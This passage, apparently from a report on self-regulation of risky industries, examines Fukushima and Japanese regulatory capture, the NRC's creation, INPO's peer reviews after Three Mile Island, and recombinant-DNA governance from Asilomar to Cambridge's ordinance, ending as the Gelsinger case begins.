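### Japan's voluntary safeguards

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government. In 1992 the commission recommended that operators prepare for severe accidents, meaning those worse than a plant is designed to withstand. It left these preparations voluntary because it considered such accidents very unlikely.

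Over the following decade, the operators prepared mainly for equipment failures and human mistakes inside the plant, and mostly left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Because the measures were voluntary, an operator that left out a hazard broke no rule.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water flooded the backup power supplies, so the cooling systems failed and the fuel in three reactors melted.

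TEPCO had already calculated that a wave of this size was possible. In 2002 a government earthquake panel had warned that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008 TEPCO estimated how high a tsunami such an earthquake off Fukushima would cause. Japan Press Weekly (2011), which is linked to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that the company's estimates ranged from 8.4 to 15.7 metres, and that the plant was prepared for only 5.7 metres. TEPCO said it needed to check whether the calculation was accurate.

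According to a timeline from TEPCO (2011), the company next asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method for estimating tsunamis. It had already put off its tsunami evaluation until the final report of a wider earthquake safety check. In 2009 it told NISA about research on the Jogan tsunami, which hit the same coast in 869. On 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, it gave NISA a paper on studies suggesting that a 10-metre wave might reach the plant. It promised a new assessment by October.

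Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate, and it reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its findings included the following:

- Since 2006, both NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, and gave no specific order.
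- TEPCO had let its deadline for the earthquake safety check slip from 2009 to 2016, and NISA had tacitly accepted the delay.
- The Nuclear Safety Commission had told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power. It then asked them to write the justification for this.
- TEPCO had worked through the electricity companies' federation to resist new safety rules, because they might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

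The last two findings describe companies deliberately trying to block rules and a regulator that let them write the reasons it gave, which is evidence the American case lacks. The commission used the term "regulatory capture". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is strong on severe accidents and the loss of power, where the public interest was reasonably clear and the companies' resistance is documented. Even here, the ministry's own support for nuclear power may have produced part of the result without any lobbying.

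The case is weaker for the height of the tsunami, because experts disagreed about it. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2020) accepts that its members failed to estimate the size of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and adds that full-scale research on how tsunamis form began only in the late 1970s. It also says that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the American regulator had both cited its method for assessing tsunamis in their reports. This is some evidence that the method was respectable, although the parliamentary commission complained that power companies had been improperly involved in creating it and that NISA had adopted it without checking it.

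The seismologist Shimazaki (2017), in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波* (roughly, "The giant tsunami that was predicted but left out of damage estimates"), rejects the defence that the science was too uncertain. He points out that TEPCO's 2008 calculation, which showed water running up to 15.7 metres, nearly matched what happened, and concludes that the government's forecast was sound. Shimazaki led the panel that produced the forecast, so he is defending his own work. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled. Japan's Supreme Court relied partly on that difference in 2022, when it ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority thought a sea wall designed for the forecast wave would probably not have kept the water out.

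Even without building a huge wall, TEPCO could have put watertight doors on the rooms that held its electrical equipment, or moved some backup power to higher ground, while experts were still arguing about how high the wave could be. Japan had left this sort of preparation voluntary in 1992.

Japan made severe-accident measures compulsory after the Fukushima disaster. The Diet changed the law in 2012, and new standards took effect in July 2013. Operators must now prepare for severe accidents, including those caused by natural disasters, and have backup ways to power and cool their reactors. They must also protect each plant against the largest tsunami that a site-specific study finds plausible. The standards apply to old reactors as well as new ones, so a plant cannot restart until it meets them.

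### What did separating promotion from policing change?

The idea of splitting the AEC goes back to the Fermi permit. The Joint Committee's staff considered it in 1956 and advised against it, mainly because they doubted a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry, meanwhile, complained about slow licensing, and after the 1973 Arab oil embargo President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably faster. People who wanted stricter regulation and those who wanted quicker approvals could therefore support the same reform.

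The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the AEC's safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its development work to another agency. The NRC made the final decisions on safety and had no reactor programme of its own to defend. In January 1979, for example, it withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a study begun under the AEC. The study had rated the risk from reactors as very small compared with other dangers, but critics had argued that the data did not support this rating.

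Some of the change came before the split. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC was making "a mockery" of a new environmental law. The agency's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, and he told industry leaders that the AEC would no longer fight their political battles and should act as a referee for the public. He did this while the AEC still had its dual mandate, but his approach might not have outlasted him. After the split, an NRC chairman could not bring back the promotional job without a new law.

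Japan made a similar split in September 2012, when it replaced NISA with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economics ministry. The law also restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. But most of the authority's first staff came from the bodies it replaced, so the split could change whom they answered to faster than it could change their thinking.

The American regulator, the NRC, had the same difficulty. It inherited the AEC's staff and the AEC's belief, shared by the industry, that a reactor was most likely to lose its cooling water through a break in a large pipe. In March 1979 a much smaller fault, a valve that stuck open, began the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators made it far worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned everyone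 else.

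## Why did nuclear operators police one another after Three Mile Island, and did it work?

The accident at Three Mile Island melted part of the reactor's fuel and alarmed people nationwide. Every company that owned a reactor had reason to worry about how voters and regulators would respond, and within nine months the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. American reactors then became much more reliable, which makes INPO the strongest historical case for self-regulation. But INPO has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant, so it may not account for all of the improvement.

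### What the Kemeny Commission asked for

A twelve-member presidential commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, investigated the accident. It blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The plant's owner had trained its control-room operators as the NRC required, but Time's *Energy* reported that the commission judged those standards "shallow". The company had therefore obeyed a binding rule that did little to prepare its staff for the accident.

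The commission also criticised the NRC in its chapter *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It said that once officials had labelled a safety problem "generic", no individual plant had to solve it before getting a licence, so the label could become a convenient way to put off a hard decision. It added that the volume of regulations tended to narrow the industry's attention.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called for stricter federal regulation, but it warned that meeting federal standards would not guarantee safety. It said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence" for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, with independent evaluations to check them. It also wanted an organization to collect reports of malfunctions from every plant and share them quickly. The commission suggested INPO for the job and described it as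 "recently created", so the companies had started work before the commission made its recommendations.

### Why the companies cared about one another's plants

Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, the economists Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain that he was right because there are other ways to make electricity, so the country could close all its nuclear plants after another accident and still have enough power.

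Suppose fifty companies each own a reactor worth $1 billion, and a serious accident at any one of them would lead the government to close all fifty. One company can save $3 million a year by cutting its training, but the cut adds 1 in 1,000 to its chance of an accident each year. The added risk costs the company an average of $1 million a year, so it still gains $2 million. The other forty-nine companies together lose an average of $49 million a year, so they would be willing to spend a few million on inspectors to prevent the cut.

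The companies' interest is not quite the same as the public's. When forty-nine companies police a fiftieth, they are concerned with the value of their own reactors, not with harm to the people who live near the fiftieth company's. But the two interests overlap for the worst accidents, because those could end the industry.

### How INPO puts pressure on a company

INPO is a non-profit, and every American operator of nuclear plants belongs to it. It has no legal power to close a plant, but it reports problems at a plant to people who have some power over the plant's managers.

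Each review begins with an inspection by a team that includes engineers from other utilities, who know from their own work how a plant should run. The team assesses the staff's knowledge, the condition of the equipment, the procedures and the management. Taylor and Wolak cite testimony that INPO carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews between 1980 and 2010, an average of more than 16 per plant.

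INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in front of his managers and sends the company a written report. In its early years INPO sent these reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. The political scientist Joseph Rees read dozens of them and noticed how tactful they were. He concluded that INPO's staff were "pulling their punches" because the companies' chief executives, who were INPO's most powerful constituency, were nervous about what the reports might say. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, said in 2010 that this had made discussions of problems more open.

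At a closed session each year, INPO's president shows the chief executives every company's grade, from one (the best) to five. One chief executive who had attended told Rees that those whose companies got ones received praise and a plaque, while those whose companies got fours and fives had to listen to a frank discussion of their problems. He called this "management by embarrassment" and said that "none of us want to be viewed as a poor performer among our peers".

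Members face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. In a presentation on INPO's methods, Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds members to account. If an insurer charges more for a badly run plant, the company pays for poor performance every year, even if it never has an accident.

If a company still refuses to change, INPO can bypass its managers and go to the board of directors. Taylor and Wolak report that INPO has several times pressed owners to shut a plant, delay starting one up or replace the company's management. The owners also know that the NRC has the legal power to close a plant if they ignore the problem for too long.

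INPO's founders wanted people from outside the industry on its board, to make it independent. But they feared that companies would not respect such a board, so they filled it with chief executives from the industry instead. This probably made companies more willing to listen to INPO, but it also put the people INPO graded in charge of it. INPO's early reports were timid, which suggests that its staff felt pressure from those executives.

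### Peach Bottom

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based his study of INPO on well over a hundred interviews. His best-known example is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Taylor and Wolak retell his account:

1. INPO inspected the plant and found that its managers would not enforce proper standards. It also found too little support from head office and "long-standing company practices" that got in the way of change.
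2. A year later, INPO inspected again and still found serious problems.
3. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric and met him and other executives in private.
4. INPO inspected once more and found that the plant still had many problems.
5. INPO set up a panel of people from the industry, who harshly criticised the company's senior managers.
6. The company's board pushed its top managers into "early retirement". Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

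People in the industry often cite this as the first time INPO forced a company to follow its recommendations. It shows that INPO could reach a company's directors when its executives would not listen, but also that the process could be slow, since the same executives stayed in charge through at least three bad inspections. In December 1984, five years after it was founded, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom and called the problems longstanding, according to the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

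The NRC was also watching the plant. In 1985, according to the same group, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The directors had to consider what the NRC might do as well as what the rest of the industry thought of them, so Peach Bottom doesn't show that INPO would have won without a regulator.

### Did the plants become safer?

The clearest change was that the plants ran more. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it makes in a year as a share of what it would make at full power all year. Taylor and Wolak report that the capacity factor of American nuclear plants as a whole rose from less than 50 per cent in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. Nuclear plants cost little to run once built, so their owners run them whenever they can, and a low capacity factor usually means that a plant has spent a lot of time broken down or under repair.

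Unplanned shutdowns are closer to a measure of safety, because they often start with a malfunction. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell, who found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell significantly after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been the worst before the accident. INPO compiles an index that combines measures such as the capacity factor and the number of automatic shutdowns, and the average score nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

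No American plant had another major accident in the three decades after Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence that INPO worked than it sounds. If the industry had a 1 in 50 chance of a major accident each year, it would have a 55 per cent chance of going thirty years without one. If INPO had halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 74 per cent. Researchers therefore study smaller events, such as shutdowns and fires, which happen often enough to count. The capacity factor is a less reliable guide to safety, because a reactor that its owner keeps running with a suspicious leak also has a high capacity factor until the leak becomes serious.

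The plants probably became safer, but INPO was only one of several possible causes. The capacity factor was already rising before INPO existed. In a review ten years after the accident, the NRC described substantial changes in its own practices and the industry's. Operators also gained experience, and the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell from the time each plant opened, although it fell faster after Three Mile Island.

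Ownership also became more concentrated. In 1991, 101 utilities owned at least part of a nuclear plant, but by 2012 ten utilities owned more than 70 per cent of the industry's capacity. The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25. A company that runs several plants can apply what it learns at one to the others. Some states also began to reward owners for running their plants more. In 1988, for example, California fixed a price for electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant that was well above the cost of generating it.

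Taylor and Wolak call INPO "a major factor" in the improvement. That is plausible, particularly because the worst plants improved most, as we would expect if embarrassment motivated their chief executives. But those plants also had the most room to improve and probably got the most attention from the NRC. Every operator joined INPO, which is one of its main strengths but makes its effect very hard to measure, because researchers have no non-members to compare with its members.

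### What happened when plants had to compete?

Commercial pressure increased in the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the plants that were sold with how it changed at the plants that utilities kept. This comparison removes the effect of anything that improved all plants equally, such as a new federal rule. She found that safety was, if anything, better after the sales. Her summary of the study (2014) lists reductions in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates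 are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity after they were sold, so their owners weren't avoiding incidents by running them less.

Hausman attributes this to the large sums that owners in a competitive market lose when a plant shuts down. Taylor and Wolak report that around 2012 a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, while its electricity usually sold for $50 to $60. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned about $40,000 an hour above its running costs, so its owner lost nearly $1 million for every day it was shut down. A utility with regulated prices could often recover its costs from customers, so it had less reason to prevent problems or fix them quickly.

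The same incentive can make an owner take risks. In the summer of 2011, the price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. A reactor of that size could then earn almost $3 million in one hour. Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might keep it running when it should shut down for safety, and they think the danger is greater at older plants.

Hausman's results are good evidence against the view that companies under commercial pressure always neglect safety. She cautions that she could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. Most importantly, she thinks safety improved because a strong regulator could shut down an unsafe plant, which made carelessness expensive. We can learn little about INPO from her study, because the plants in both groups belonged to it.

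### Could INPO's training programme replace a rule?

Poor training was one of the main problems at Three Mile Island. In a law that took effect in January 1983, Congress gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training at nuclear plants. INPO was already setting up a system to accredit training programmes. It was unclear whether the NRC could rely on that system or had to write its own rule.

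The NRC's staff proposed a rule in February 1984, and the industry objected. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a history of the dispute, INPO's retiring president warned that a rule would "end the march to excellence". The industry argued that companies would stop trying to do better than the NRC required. But NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote, after the industry had pressed for weaker requirements on operators' experience, that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

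In January 1985 a senator introduced a bill to create a national academy for training nuclear workers. In March the NRC endorsed INPO's programme and promised not to write new rules for two years, provided the industry kept its own promises. The industry therefore faced a deadline and a clear threat of legislation. It set up its own academy by September, and within five months INPO had accredited 131 training programmes at 31 sites. INPO's president said he would publicly name any utility that missed its deadlines.

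After watching accreditation visits and checking programmes at eight utilities, the NRC concluded that training was improving, and in 1988 it again decided not to write a rule. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Congress had ordered the NRC to set compulsory requirements. The NRC's policy only encouraged utilities to seek accreditation, and the court held that "nonmandatory suggestions" were not enough.

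The judges decided what the law required, not whether INPO's training was good. The legal question still mattered in practice, because if a utility had let its training decline under the 1985 policy, the NRC would have had to write a training rule before it could enforce one.

The NRC issued its rule in April 1993, more than nine years after Congress's deadline. Its staff had drafted a detailed version, but the commissioners unanimously rejected it because they thought it might disrupt training programmes that were working well. The final rule required the systematic method that the industry already used to design training, and the NRC wrote that accredited programmes would not have to change. This was a sensible way to combine self-regulation with law, because the industry supplied most of the content and the NRC could now enforce it.

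The rule therefore didn't test the industry's warning that regulation would end its progress toward excellence. The industry might have been right about the detailed version of the rule, which the commissioners rejected.

The long delay resembles regulatory capture in some ways. The industry openly pressed the NRC to drop its rule and succeeded for several years. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires showing that this harmed the public, for example by leaving training worse than it would have been under the rule. The NRC's evaluations suggest that training was improving. But Taylor and Wolak note that several commentators think the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO. If so, the NRC is less likely to notice when INPO is wrong.

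### What secrecy buys and what it costs

INPO also collects information about malfunctions at nuclear plants and sends reports to all its members, so that they can learn from faults at other plants. Its analysts interview the workers involved. In 1982 it began sharing the reports with the NRC on the understanding that the agency would not pass them on. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which generally requires federal agencies to release their documents, but the NRC refused.

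INPO and the NRC argued that workers would speak less freely if the public could read INPO's reports. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit found no evidence of this in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991). Workers already knew that their employers and federal regulators would read what they said, and INPO also sent the reports to other utilities, suppliers and an insurer. INPO accepted that it would keep writing the reports just as carefully if they became public, and the NRC admitted that it could require companies to hand them over.

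The full court threw out that judgment, reheard the case and sided with the NRC by seven votes to four in the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The majority ruled that an agency can keep commercial information secret if a company supplied it voluntarily and would not normally publish it. If the company was required to supply the information, the agency still has to show that releasing it would do harm. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the dissenting judges thought this went against the purpose of the Act.

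The ruling made it easier to keep information secret if a company volunteered it than if the law required it. This encourages companies to share information with a regulator, and it also gives them a reason to prefer voluntary arrangements to legal requirements, even when both would cover the same documents.

The evidence that secrecy makes people more candid is stronger for INPO's inspection reports than for its reports on malfunctions. Inspectors may write that a particular executive is doing a bad job, and Rees saw that these reports were mild when other companies could read them. A report on a faulty valve is less likely to damage anyone's career. The case for secrecy therefore depends on what a document contains, and doesn't justify keeping everything INPO writes from the public.

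Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check INPO's work. People who lived near Peach Bottom had no right to see the plant's grade, and they could not have known that INPO had been arguing with the company over its management. Researchers can't easily find out whether plants with poor grades went on to have more problems, or whether INPO ever gave a good grade to a dangerous plant.

This is less serious because the NRC has its own inspectors and plant owners must report safety incidents to it directly. The judges in 1991 noted that these reports contain essentially the same facts as INPO's, although they lack INPO's frank analysis. Without the NRC, the public would have had to take the industry's word for almost everything.

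### The conditions that made INPO work

Ellis credits INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives, its focus on safety, the industry's support, and INPO's own accountability and independence. Most of these describe how the companies designed INPO. Its circumstances mattered at least as much:

- **One bad operator could ruin the rest.** The national commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, which considered a similar body for oil drilling, emphasised this point. In a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, it wrote that an industry's reputation depends on "its lowest-performing members".
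- **Every operator joined.** Nobody can run a nuclear plant without a federal licence, so there was no unnoticed fringe of free riders.
- **The companies were not close rivals.** In INPO's early years, most were utilities with regulated prices. They lost few customers by showing one another how they worked, and they could often recover the cost of safety measures from their customers.
- **The inspectors understood the work.** David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board and wants AI companies to create a similar body, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that self-regulation worked because the industry supplied the best experts.
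- **Bad grades reached people who could act on them.** Chief executives saw how they compared with their peers, and a company's directors could replace managers who ignored INPO.
- **The government could close a plant.** Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, said that a body like INPO could help the oil industry if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported. INPO has had that backing since the day it opened, so its record can't tell us how well it would have worked alone.

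## Did scientists' restraint over recombinant DNA survive the arrival of companies?

Unlike INPO, the biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974 had no federal regulator behind them, because no agency yet had rules for the work. They seem to have kept their promise, but they had to keep it for less than a year, and nobody yet had a product to sell. When companies took up the technique, the federal safety guidelines did not bind them, and a city council passed the first law that did.

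Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining a gene from one organism to a carrier, usually a small piece of DNA that can enter a living cell and multiply there. If the cell is a bacterium, its descendants carry the gene too and may make the gene's product, such as insulin. Drug companies became interested for this reason.

### A pause, a meeting and a set of guidelines

Worry about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to splice DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria would copy and spread harmful genes. He telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to talk him out of the experiment, and Berg dropped it. Cook-Deegan tells the story in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper he wrote for the American national bioethics commission.

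By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown how to splice genes in bacteria, which made the question urgent. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to postpone two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. Boyer and Cohen both signed it, though they were among those with the most to gain from going ahead.

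The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in February 1975. Berg's committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. The 16 reporters there agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The participants mostly discussed how to do the research safely, not whether to do it. They expected the technique to be useful, but the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said there had "as yet been no practical application".

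On the day the meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the meeting's draft conclusions as interim rules. In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that ranked experiments by risk and required stronger precautions for riskier ones. Physical precautions ranged from P1, the least strict, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory. Scientists also had to use strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

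Cook-Deegan knows of no scientist who broke the voluntary pause. But the promise was fairly easy to keep, because it covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field, and only about seven months passed between the letter and the interim rules. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a violation might have gone undetected.

The field was also less united than people tend to remember. Loke notes in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that Cohen and James Watson both signed the 1974 letter but voted against the Asilomar recommendations. Vermeer's description of a small community that agreed on the risks therefore fits 1974 better than 1975, when some of the same people thought the precautions went too far.

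### The gap that Congress left

NIH enforced its guidelines through grants. A university laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding, so they worked much like a binding rule for academic scientists. The guidelines were at most a voluntary commitment for companies that took no federal money, because those companies had no grants to lose.

In early 1977 Congress seemed certain to close this gap, and people who followed the debate argued about what the law would say. Members had introduced two bills to regulate the research by 7 March, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. On 17 March the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) took evidence on three bills. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, testified that the public should expect strict safety conditions until scientists understood the risks better.

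None of the bills became law. The historian Susan Wright called this outcome a "non-decision" by Congress about private work, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of how the debate affected companies around Boston.

Private laboratories could therefore choose whether to follow the guidelines, and Cook-Deegan reports that they generally did. He thinks scientists complied at first because they worried about the hazards, and later also because they saw that a violation could destroy public trust and threaten their research. Bills were pending in Congress, so they were complying under the threat of law. Several companies also asked the biohazards committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to review their plans before they sought public approval.

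The evidence that companies complied is weaker than the evidence for universities. NIH had no authority over companies without federal funding, so it had no good way to detect violations.

### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, acted before Congress held its hearing. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA and had announced a public meeting about the building in a small newspaper notice that didn't mention the technique. In June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the universities for years, called hearings. He wanted to know why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

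The council halted the research for three months and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under guidelines slightly stricter than NIH's.

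On 7 February 1977 the council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It applied to "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city, whoever paid for them. It required compliance with the NIH guidelines, added some health monitoring of laboratory workers, and banned the most hazardous class of experiments. A city biohazards committee could visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the building. Closure was the more serious penalty, since a full year of fines came to only $73,000.

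The ordinance put the scientists' own standards into law and closed the gap in coverage within one small city. But the law was fragile too. By 1979 so many people had left the biohazards committee that its chairman warned nobody would be left to enforce the rules. The council had also accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978 when it passed another one. City officials found out in 1980 from Biogen, a new biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in the city and could have kept quiet if it had hoped to avoid regulation.

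Biogen instead helped the city write a new version. The 1977 ordinance had dealt mainly with research, in which laboratories usually grew less than 10 litres of bacteria at a time. A pilot plant for making a drug would need at least ten times as much, and a full factory thousands of litres. That raised new questions, such as how to handle the waste. Some of the sewers near Biogen's site were leaky wooden pipes more than a hundred years old, and the company agreed to sterilise its waste before it left the building.

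The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one. It set up a separate approval process for large-scale work and made companies pay the costs of complying. It also gave Biogen an assurance the company badly wanted, that once it had a permit, the city would inspect it every year but would not reconsider whether it could operate.

The new arrangements soon faced a small test. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating for a pilot plant, a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president ended up sampling sewer water and answering city officials' questions. The city still allowed the plant, and no residents came to the hearings to object.

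### Did the law drive companies away?

Cambridge's rules drove some research away. The MIT biologist David Baltimore complained that the city had banned work that NIH allowed. Some Harvard scientists borrowed laboratory space elsewhere while waiting for their own building. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared delays and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

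Companies in California also tried to avoid local rules. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because its managers worried about protests in Berkeley. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed rules of its own, Cetus stayed and hoped the city wouldn't enforce them. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's faster growth in California partly to looser regulation.

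Biogen had considered going elsewhere too. One of its investors warned it about the Cambridge biohazards committee, and the company told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference". But internal documents that Scheffler examined show that Biogen's American scientists thought it essential to be near Harvard and MIT. Its vice-president for finance also noted that the dispute over recombinant DNA had been settled in Cambridge, while nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do.

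Another company, the Genetics Institute, ran into opposition in two cities that had no rules on recombinant DNA. It first chose neighbouring Somerville, where about 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the aldermen refused a permit, and the city began to consider a complete ban. The company then tried Boston, where hundreds of people attended hearings and the city adopted an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The Genetics Institute opened a laboratory in Boston but could not expand into manufacturing on the site, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

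A strict rule that stays the same can cost a company less than no rule. Suppose a company wants to build a plant for $10 million. In one town it must spend $500,000 to meet strict safety rules, but its permit is then secure. The next town has no rules, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that frightened residents will get the plant closed soon after it opens. That risk costs the company $1 million on average, so the town with strict rules is cheaper. A bank deciding whether to lend for the plant will probably reach the same conclusion.

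By 2024, about ninety Massachusetts towns had similar rules. By then, property developers and the industry's own association were often the ones asking for regulations. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, presents the Cambridge law as one reason the Boston area came to lead the world in biotechnology.

There is strong evidence that the law didn't drive the industry away, but much weaker evidence that it attracted the industry. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, whose professors founded some of these companies and wanted to work near their own laboratories. A town with the same ordinance but no universities might have attracted no companies.

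Cambridge's officials had also changed their minds about the industry. A tax limit that Massachusetts voters passed in 1980 made cities more eager to attract business. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that Vellucci promised to "roast" him at a public hearing but told him privately, "I want you here." The city was now promoting the companies it regulated, the same conflict the Atomic Energy Commission had faced. By that time, though, most scientists thought the hazard was small.

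### The race to clone insulin

The best-known violation of the NIH guidelines happened at a university. In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, including one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and one at Harvard. Under the guidelines, laboratories could use only DNA carriers that NIH's director had certified as safe. At UCSF, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier called pBR322, which NIH's advisory committee had approved in January but the director had not certified.

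Cook-Deegan sets out what happened next:

1. On 4 February a laboratory meeting discussed the fact that pBR322 was not certified.
2. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the gene.
3. On 19 March he destroyed the bacteria, on the advice of his department chairman, William Rutter, who had spoken to NIH's deputy director.
4. After NIH certified a different carrier on 18 April, Ullrich cloned the gene again.
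5. On 23 May UCSF announced the success at a press conference, without mentioning the first attempt.
6. On 30 September the journal *Science* revealed the violation.

Ullrich had been in the country only six months and apparently didn't realise that approval and certification were different things. News of NIH's decisions often travelled by telephone, and the NIH office in charge admitted it was "desperately understaffed". Another UCSF researcher, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with a different gene. The experiments were not dangerous. NIH certified pBR322 that July, and it turned out to be safer than the carrier Ullrich used the second time.

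An honest mistake explains why he started, but not why the laboratory still had the bacteria six weeks after the February meeting. Competition may explain the delay, since the first laboratory to clone the gene would win fame and perhaps a valuable patent. UCSF and NIH both investigated and took no further action. Years later, a federal judge in a patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly relied on facts that neither investigation had uncovered. Some of those facts were still disputed when Cook-Deegan wrote.

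The case is more worrying as a failure of verification than as a safety scare. The public found out six months after Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, and only because a journalist investigated. In October, after the UCSF scientists had admitted the violation, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that others in the field were now asking how the UCSF group had worked so fast under such strict rules when the Harvard group was taking much longer. Competitors know how long the work should take, so they can notice things that an inspector would miss, but this only helps if they speak up before the violation is public.

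Cook-Deegan counts only one other real violation of the guidelines in this period. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, which also broke the rules on human research. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. These penalties worked because Cline depended on NIH's money and on other scientists' respect. A company with private investors would have had less to fear from losing either.

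### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

By the 1990s physicians were using recombinant DNA to try to treat patients, usually by putting a working gene into a disabled virus that carried it into the patient's cells. Researchers now had much closer ties to the companies that hoped to sell the resulting treatments.

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder that he controlled fairly well with drugs and a strict diet. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that would not benefit him directly. On 13 September 1999 researchers infused the virus into an artery leading to his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

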